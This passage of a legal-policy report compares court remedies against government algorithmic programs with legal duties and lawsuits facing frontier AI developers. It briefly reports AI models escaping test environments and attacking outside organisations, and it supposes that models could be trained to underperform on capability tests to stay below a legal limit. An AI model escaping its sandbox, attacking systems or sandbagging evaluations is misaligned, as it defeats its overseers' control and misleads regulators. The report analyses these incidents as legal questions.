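Recent American cases have cast doubt on the theory. *Remedies for a Constitutional Crisis* (Baude, Bray and Levy, 2026) cites a July 2025 newspaper count in which the second Trump administration was accused of defying or frustrating court oversight in 57 of the 165 lawsuits it had lost. The Associated Press review by Thanawala covered a longer period but counted 31 lawsuits, because it included only those in which a judge had ruled that the administration was violating an order. Former judges and legal scholars told the AP that they could recall at most a few violations during a full term of other recent presidents.

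One dispute in the review resembles the Arkansas case. In December 2025 a judge permanently blocked the Education Department from ending grants that paid for school psychologists and social workers. The department then introduced new rules, including an initial limit of six months' funding, and some schools sent layoff notices. Sixteen states said the department was evading the injunction. The department replied that the injunction did not cover the limit, and the judge had not ruled by early May 2026.

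The government's supporters dispute that it has been defying court orders. Will Chamberlain of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, said officials were "generally complying, appealing and winning", and higher courts have often sided with the administration. A successful appeal may show that the original order was wrong, but does not excuse disobeying it while it was in force.

Baude and colleagues find that the norm has weakened without disappearing. The administration still claims to obey every order, which implies that open defiance would be improper. In June 2025 it also brought back Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom it had wrongly deported to El Salvador, after officials had repeatedly said he would not return. Penalties may also become more likely. News From The States' *Appeals court poised to allow contempt probe of DHS deportation flights* (2026) reports that in September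 most judges on a federal appeals court seemed inclined to let a criminal contempt investigation of officials continue.

Courts' distrust of information from the government is another change, and it affects supervised remedies in particular. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* lists 90 cases in which courts distrusted such information, compared with 34 in which they raised concerns about disobedience. Parrillo found in the 2019 essay that a judge who oversees an agency depends heavily on the agency's own account of why it is falling short. If judges cannot trust that account, long redesigns like Idaho's become harder to supervise.

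Many of the recent disputes concern policies that matter greatly to the president. Few benefit formulas matter that much, so shame may still get an ordinary welfare agency to comply.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

Michigan and Poland are not in the opening comparison, so they provide a small test of the patterns. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to make automated fraud findings. The resulting lawsuit alleged that the agency had falsely accused thousands of people and seized their wages, tax refunds and other assets without due process (State of Michigan, 2022). As under Robodebt, the accused had to prove their innocence.

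Grant Bauserman and others brought a class action in 2015, the same year the agency stopped making the automated findings, so the remaining dispute was over money. In 2019 the state's supreme court allowed the case to proceed but limited the class to people from whom the agency had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015. That excluded people it had collected from earlier, although the program had been running since 2013.

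The main ruling, the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), allowed the claimants to seek damages for the violation of their rights. It came on 26 July 2022, and less than three months later the state settled for $20 million. Michigan Public (2022) notes that the attorney general, Dana Nessel, had criticised the agency's "egregious act" while campaigning in 2018 but kept fighting the case in office. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, the court approved the settlement in late January 2024, about a decade after the program began.

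The case fits the pattern in which practices tend to end before the decisive ruling and money comes much later. It also shows that a ruling on liability can help bring about a settlement. The state resisted for seven years, then settled within three months of a ruling that it could owe damages. The Robodebt claimants never obtained such a ruling.

### Poland's profiling of the unemployed

Poland required all its job centres to profile unemployed people from 2014 to 2019, according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, a study of the system. An adviser asked standard questions about how far a person was from the labour market and how ready they were to work, then used a computerised tool to assign one of three profiles. The adviser had the final say, but the profile limited the help a job centre could offer. People in the third group, those rated furthest from work, had little access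 to ordinary job placement, and many of the special programmes meant for them did not exist in practice because local councils were not interested in running them.

The national ombudsman challenged the system. The Constitutional Tribunal's *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018) struck down only the provision that let a minister set the profiling procedure by regulation. The tribunal rejected the complaint that people had no separate way to appeal against their profile. It gave the government 12 months before the provision lost force.

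Parliament could have fixed this fault by moving the procedure from the regulation into a statute. Instead, the government proposed to abolish profiling from 14 June 2019, the day before the provision would lapse. Profiling did not return, so such faults do not always lead governments to adopt a system again.

The explanatory note to the bill, published by the Sejm (the lower house of parliament), gives as reasons that the ruling made the system unworkable in its existing form and that job centres disliked it. In a 2016 survey of 327 centres, 44.6% said profiling did not help them direct support better, and another 21.4% could not say whether it was useful. State auditors found that unemployed people misunderstood some questions and that the fixed categories made it harder to help them. The system had few defenders left when the court ruled, unlike facial recognition in Britain or the police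 platform in Hesse.

A milder approach replaced it. Draft EU funding rules required countries to profile jobseekers and assess their needs, but did not define profiling. The Polish government expected to meet this condition with individual action plans, which job centres would adapt to each person's education, experience and circumstances. Job centres could now offer any form of help to anyone.

GISWatch, a civil society publication on digital rights, calls the case a "successful human rights intervention". That fits how the practice ended, but not what happened to people who had refused to be profiled. They had lost their official status as unemployed for 120 days after a first refusal and up to 270 days after a third. Under the bill, anyone still serving a penalty had to wait for it to expire before registering again, and earlier refusals would still count towards longer penalties in future.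 The government argued that ending the penalties early would be unfair to people who had already served theirs in full.

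## What carries over to legal duties on frontier AI developers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a few large companies develop them. Most statutes that impose safety duties on those companies took effect in 2025 or later, so there is little record of how well they work. Judges in the government cases, by contrast, could draw on decades of human rights and administrative law.

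### The duties and who enforces them

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. For the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, they must also test for dangers, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports. Providers of models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to make those models comply.

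The Commission acts through its AI Office, which can go through five stages:

1. It talks to the company. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool.
2. It demands information, and can fine a company simply for refusing.
3. It examines the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and as much access as the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging that would track the evaluators.
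4. It requires the company to reduce a risk or, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them legally binding, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.
5. It imposes a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage becomes the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million.

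Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures much earlier, including keeping a model off the market, if the evidence suggests a breach and there is a risk of serious damage. These measures resemble a court's interim order, but the Commission issues them itself and the company must go to court to challenge them.

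Binding commitments resemble a consent order. The Commission can reopen a case if the company breaks its commitments, if the Commission relied on misleading information, or if the risks change significantly. By contrast, when new evidence emerged in Australia's Robodebt case, class members had to ask for permission to appeal years late.

In the United States, the main duties come from state laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Both laws apply their main duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

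| Law | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | Can private parties sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documentation, risk assessment, incident reports | The higher of €15 million or 3% of turnover | European Commission | No, but companies that build on a model can complain to the Commission |
| California SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | Only whistleblowers, over retaliation |
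| New York RAISE Act | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney general | No |

New York's lawmakers weakened their act before it took effect. The version they passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also forbade developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended act resembles California's and omits the ban on deployment, the part closest to a suspension.

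Illinois went further on inspection with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). The audits begin in 2028. An auditor can find a fault before anyone is harmed, whereas outsiders who read a published framework mostly learn what a company intends to do. Australia's Royal Commission wanted a similar outside check on government programs but did not get one.

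The American penalties are small for these companies. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. A developer might still want to avoid the publicity, much as American agencies try to avoid contempt findings that carry no real penalty.

The people affected also have a smaller role than in the government cases, all of which began when someone sued or threatened to sue. Most of the new duties on developers depend on a public authority deciding to act. That authority has more expertise and stronger investigative powers than Deanna Amato or the Bari teachers had, but it may have political reasons not to act.

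### The first test of the EU's powers

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. The AI Office sent both companies requests for information. It had first judged the documents they disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Euronews, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

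By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

It is uncertain whether the Act covers the two incidents, because it exempts research activities and both occurred during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have questioned the AI Office's powers for that reason. The people who spoke about the planned investigations argued, in contrast, that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research.

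If the exemption applies, the Commission could be well equipped to deal with a product on the market but unable to penalise a developer for a dangerous experiment. California's law partly addresses this by requiring large developers to report their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

### The lawsuit to stop more capable models

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

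They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, an older statute that lets private plaintiffs ask for an injunction against unlawful or unfair business practices, but not for damages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems build better versions of themselves
- creating AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence
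- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying models that break into other people's computers
- deploying models that their developers may lose control of.

They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a harm to the community's health or comfort. Much of their evidence comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes executives' warnings about catastrophe and says OpenAI did not discover the July break-in until days later.

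A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim has a basis, but the companies will probably contest it.

EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes two requests in the suit. The first would bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their most capable ones on the day of the complaint. The second would bar them from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable AI. These requests are narrower than the halt to frontier development described in reports of the suit, because existing models could stay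 in use and a company could release a cheaper model of equal ability.

Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response in court and no judge had ruled.

Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, considers the evidence of safety and control problems substantial but thinks the injunction will be much harder to win. Developers may be able to manage a system adequately without fully understanding it, as people do with aircraft and medicines. Even if they cannot, the plaintiffs must still show that a general law on business practices allows a judge to stop an entire line of development. A court may well think that decision belongs to a legislature,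 particularly in a state that has just passed its own law on frontier models.

Florida's request is narrower. The state sued OpenAI in June 2026 under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and in September asked the court to stop the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, from developing models without third-party guardrails. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, the state also wants to bar them from offering ChatGPT to minors. The motion was still pending in mid-November.

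After Florida's filing, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards. The filing may have prompted the pause, but the break-ins had also brought pressure from regulators and the press. No court order enforces the pause, so OpenAI can decide when the safeguards are good enough. The Home Office similarly kept control of what replaced its visa-sorting tool by withdrawing the tool voluntarily.

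Developers who slow down together face a different legal risk. A lawsuit filed in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). A pause ordered by a court or regulator might therefore be legally safer for a company than one agreed with its competitors.

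### Suspension works on servers but not on copies

Most frontier developers keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control or rent, and customers send requests over the internet. This lets the developer withdraw such a model from everyone at once.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An executive order that June had called for a voluntary arrangement for government access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the source for this account, concludes that a licensing system now exists in practice.

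The withdrawal shows that a government can take a hosted model off the market quickly. It is weaker evidence about what courts can do, because no judge ordered it and a court would normally hear the company's objections first. Withdrawing a model from customers also leaves its weights intact, which is why Anthropic could restore the two models so easily. A ban on sales would therefore not by itself stop a developer from using a model internally, and the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened in internal tests.

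Released weights are different because anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Suppose 10,000 people download a model's weights before a court orders the developer to withdraw the model. Even if the developer complies fully by deleting its public files within an hour, the 10,000 copies still work and people can go on sharing them. The court could order websites to remove the files, which would make them harder to find but would not recall the copies already downloaded. A suspension of such a model therefore has to come before the release, when there may be little evidence of harm.

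Judges may also hesitate to switch off a hosted model that many people depend on. Germany's constitutional court faced a similar difficulty with Hesse's police platform and let it keep running under temporary limits. A court could likewise forbid a dangerous use of an AI model, such as letting it act alone on the open internet, and leave the rest of the service running.

### Disclosure of logs, tests and the model itself

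Source code explains little about a model that learned its behaviour from data, as the comparison with Spain's electricity-discount software showed. Records of what the model has done and tests on it are better evidence.

In the copyright cases against OpenAI, a court ordered that kind of disclosure. The New York Times and other publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had erased. The duty to preserve new logs ended that September.

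In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing details that identified users. OpenAI had proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations related to the lawsuit, arguing that almost all the rest were irrelevant and that users expected privacy. Wang concluded that removing identifying details and restricting who could see the logs would protect users sufficiently, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

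The judge in Idaho had used a similar compromise for the commercial questionnaire behind people's care budgets. The OpenAI orders went further in one respect, by first requiring the company to keep evidence it would normally have destroyed. This matters for frontier models, which produce huge numbers of logs that a company may have privacy or cost reasons to delete.

Users' conversations can show whether a model copied an article. They are less helpful for judging whether a model could escape from a test or help someone make a biological weapon, since ordinary users seldom try to get it to do either. To judge that, investigators need the developer's test results and incident records, and preferably to run the model themselves. The Commission has the power to ask for all of this, but a private plaintiff would have to persuade a judge that each item was relevant to the claim.

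Developers also object to disclosure in principle. In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over a Californian law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" in its complaint, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A frontier developer's income depends on its models, so it has a stronger case for confidentiality than the Spanish state had for its electricity-discount software. Giving access to regulators and experts who are bound to secrecy largely meets that objection, though the public then has to trust their conclusions.

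### Redesign when the model keeps changing

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, when GPT-4 was the company's leading model. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025. The combined suits by authors and news publishers were still pending in November 2026, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (November 2026). A court order to redesign GPT-4 would therefore have come long after OpenAI replaced the model.

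Idaho had the opposite problem, because its old care-budget formula stayed in place for more than a decade while the state failed to produce a new one. In both situations, a judge has the difficult task of describing the result in terms that someone can check. The participants' and the state's experts could not agree on how to correct a regression formula that fitted on a page. For a frontier model, even the developer may not know how to remove a dangerous tendency reliably.

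Some of the orders now sought from American courts would be very hard to apply. Eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. No agreed test for that exists, so the parties could argue for years about whether OpenAI had complied. Florida's demand for outside guardrails would be easier to check, provided the court specified who had to approve the guardrails and what the approvers had to test.

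An order can avoid becoming obsolete by regulating how a company develops models instead of correcting a particular one. It could require tests before each release or an outside audit every year. These duties would apply to the next model, whatever the company named it, and most of what the Illinois law and the AI Act require is of this kind. But if the tests are poor, a company can carry out every one and still release a dangerous model.

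The nonprofits in California instead define the forbidden models by capability, so a company could not avoid the order by giving a successor system a new version number. However, a model may be better than its predecessor at programming and worse at medicine, and the court would need a way to decide whether it was "more capable". The court could use a fixed set of tests chosen in advance, but developers could then train their models to stay just below the limit on those tests.

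### Compensation for countable and uncountable harm

In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, the largest payment so far, to settle a class action over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries (mentioned in JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, 2026). The settlement covered roughly 480,000 works, or about $3,000 for each before legal costs. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026).

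Several features made this settlement possible. The books had titles and registered owners, so the lawyers could list the members of the class. American copyright law sets a minimum sum for each infringed work, so authors did not have to prove their losses. The judge, William Alsup, had ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic could lawfully train on books, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies for a permanent library was a separate matter. A trial over the pirated copies could have cost the company far more than it paid.

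The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files. It did not require the company to withdraw or retrain its models, and it left open whether future training would be lawful. Like the Robodebt settlements, it used records to compensate a large group for past wrongs, but the underlying activity continued because most of it was not part of the wrong being compensated.

Harm from a frontier model may be much harder to count. If a model's faulty advice costs ten million people $5 each, nobody has enough at stake to sue alone, and few could prove that the model caused the loss. A class action can combine small claims, but the members still need a common way to show what happened to them. People with a serious individual injury are in a better position to sue. In January 2026, for example, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle a lawsuit linked to a teenager's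 suicide.

At the other extreme, the damage could exceed what any company can pay. The nonprofits' complaint cites a warning in Anthropic's November 2026 share-offering document that a catastrophic incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. The prospect of paying damages cannot fully deter a company from risking harm that exceeds its total wealth, because beyond that point it would be bankrupt however large the harm. This is one of the better arguments for prevention through audits and interim measures. Fines do not cover victims' remaining losses, since they normally go to the government.

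### The case for and against the analogy

SyRI's opponents relied on the right to private life, Idaho's participants on due process, and Edward Bridges partly on the public sector equality duty. These rules bind public bodies but generally not private companies. A developer also doesn't make official decisions that a court could cancel and send back. Anyone suing a developer needs a claim based on a statute, a contract or an ordinary wrong such as negligence, and statutes like SB 53 mostly leave enforcement to public officials.

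The government cases were also easier to prove. Most involved a known person's debt, grade, school post or care budget, and many of the programs applied fixed rules. A person could use a payslip to show why averaging a year's income gave the wrong answer. A frontier model can give different answers to the same question, and it may still have some dangerous failures after its developer has made it safer on average. A court would have to decide how much risk is acceptable before it could find that the developer had breached its duty.

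Companies are easier to control than government agencies in some ways. Creditors can seize a company's assets, while many legal systems protect the state's. Judges who hesitate to fine a federal agency routinely fine businesses. A company that loses in court cannot pass a law to validate what it did, the way Australia's parliament did with income apportionment. But it can lobby for such a law, and it can challenge the duty itself, as xAI did with Colorado's AI law in 2026.

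Supporters of the analogy can point to problems that arise whoever the defendant is. In both settings, people trying to prove a fault need information the defendant holds. The AI Office found the voluntary disclosures of OpenAI and Anthropic inadequate, and Australia's Ombudsman was misled when it relied on the department it was investigating. Both kinds of system can be opaque even to the people responsible for them, and both can return under a new name. The Australian government renamed Robodebt three times, and AI developers routinely change names and version numbers.

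The government cases are direct evidence that defendants can obey an order while continuing the practice behind it, that late disclosure weakens claims, and that supervised redesign can take years. Extending these findings to frontier developers is an inference, because their incentives differ from a welfare department's and no court has yet supervised the redesign of a frontier model. The inference is strongest for disclosure, because a developer in the copyright litigation has already resisted a request for evidence and been overruled by the court.

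The comparison with government cases is weakest for catastrophic risk. Most claimants in those cases went to court after a program had affected them, and the remedy dealt with what had already happened. The rulings on SyRI and the German police laws are closer to a case about future risk, because the courts judged the rules themselves without finding that a particular person had suffered. But those courts could test the rules against a constitution or a human rights treaty, while the nonprofits in California are asking a judge to prevent a future disaster under a law on unfair competition.
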